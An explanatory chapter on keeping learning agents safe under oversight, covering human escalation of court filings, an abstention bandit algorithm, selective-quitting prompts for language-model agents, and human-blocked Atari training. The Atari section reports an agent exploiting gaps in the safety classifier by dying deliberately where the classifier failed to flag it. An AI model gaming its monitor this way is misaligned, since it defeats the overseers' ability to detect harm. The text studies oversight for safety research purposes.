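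Asking at a constant rate is practical if few outputs can do irreversible harm. If the tenants' system answers 1,000 questions a day and 20 of them lead to a court filing, the lawyer can spend 15 minutes on each filing and check them all in five hours. The service then needs only a reliable way to recognise a filing, which is much easier than recognising an unfamiliar situation. This stops working if the number of filings grows much faster than the number of lawyers, or if an ordinary reply can be as harmful as a filing.

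### Doing nothing when no mentor is available

Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent that cannot ask for help. In each round it can *commit* (follow a policy it already has) or *abstain*. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The agent gets bandit feedback, so abstaining reveals nothing about what committing would have earned.

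The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward changes by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between inputs. An input is stranger the farther it is from the most familiar one. Suppose half of all inputs are at distance 2, a quarter at distance 4, an eighth at distance 8, and so on. Each group adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward falls steadily with distance, an agent that always commits in the first round has an infinite expected loss. Standard bandit algorithms make this mistake because they start by trying every option once.

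Caution can't help if every input is strange. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, every input is at distance 1,000, and $L$ is 1. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. An agent that commits once may lose 999, and one that never commits may miss a total gain of 1,000, so neither can guarantee low regret.

Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on inputs beyond a distance of $\ln T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. It divides the region within that distance into small cells and commits in each cell until the results show that committing there does harm. Over a million rounds the limit is about 14, so with $L = 1$ a single commitment can lose at most about 14 points. Over $10^{12}$ rounds the limit is about 28. If the inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, average regret approaches zero as $T$ grows.

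The agent gives up more reward when strange inputs are common. If the fraction of inputs beyond distance $d$ is $1/d$, it abstains on about 7% of inputs over a million rounds, even if committing would have been fine on all of them. The algorithm also requires knowing $L$ and how noisy the rewards are. An agent that underestimates $L$ will treat distant inputs as safer than they are.

The agent still learns by making mistakes, and the algorithm only limits their size. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that an error in their model is irreparable only for a given number of rounds, because enough later rewards can make up for any finite loss. Their guarantee doesn't cover a death, or any other harm that no amount of later success can offset. The guarantee also assumes that abstaining is safe. We can't assume that for the tenants' system, because a tenant who files nothing before the deadline may lose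 their home too.

Developers can give language-model agents a similar option in the prompt. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025), one prompt requires the agent to quit if it can't rule out negative consequences for any of its possible next actions, or if it needs more information to act safely. The paper reports that selective quitting makes agents safer, but an agent that wrongly believes its actions are safe won't quit.

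### Blocking an agent's actions during training

In an early experiment, described in *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch every frame while an agent learned an Atari game. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person blocked the action, substituted a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. After about 4.5 hours, a classifier trained on the person's decisions took over the blocking for the rest of training.

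The researchers chose the catastrophes themselves, and a person could prevent each one at the last moment. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own barriers. The agents learned both games without any catastrophes. In Road Runner, where losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, oversight cut the rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 1,000 deaths in 10 million frames.

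After the human phase, a comparison agent received large penalties for catastrophes but was not blocked from causing them, and it never stopped. Saunders and colleagues traced this in Pong to forgetting. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it was no longer penalized for entering it, and further training gradually made it forget to stay out. Its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept moving between one in a billion and three in ten. When the researchers stopped training and had the agent always take its most likely action, the attempts stopped.

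The Road Runner agent also found gaps in an early version of the classifier. Dying at the right moment let it replay the first level, where points were easier to earn. After 16 million frames, it learned to wait in the top right corner for the coyote to kill it, which the classifier didn't recognise as a catastrophe. As with a reward model, training led the agent to outputs that the classifier misjudged. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's 20,000 training frames, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

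The human time required is

$$\text{time per frame} \times \text{frames per catastrophe} \times \text{catastrophes needed}.$$

In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe about once every 166 frames, and the classifier needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, so the person had to watch for about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one about every 100,000 frames. If it had been this careful from the start, collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. Saunders and colleagues estimated that Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, would take at least a year.

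A person has to watch a safer agent for longer to collect enough examples of danger. Saunders and colleagues suggested using agents that seek out catastrophes early in training, or in a simulation, so that the person sees many examples quickly. They also suggested letting the person take breaks while the agent is in familiar territory, but warned that the system for calling the person back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.
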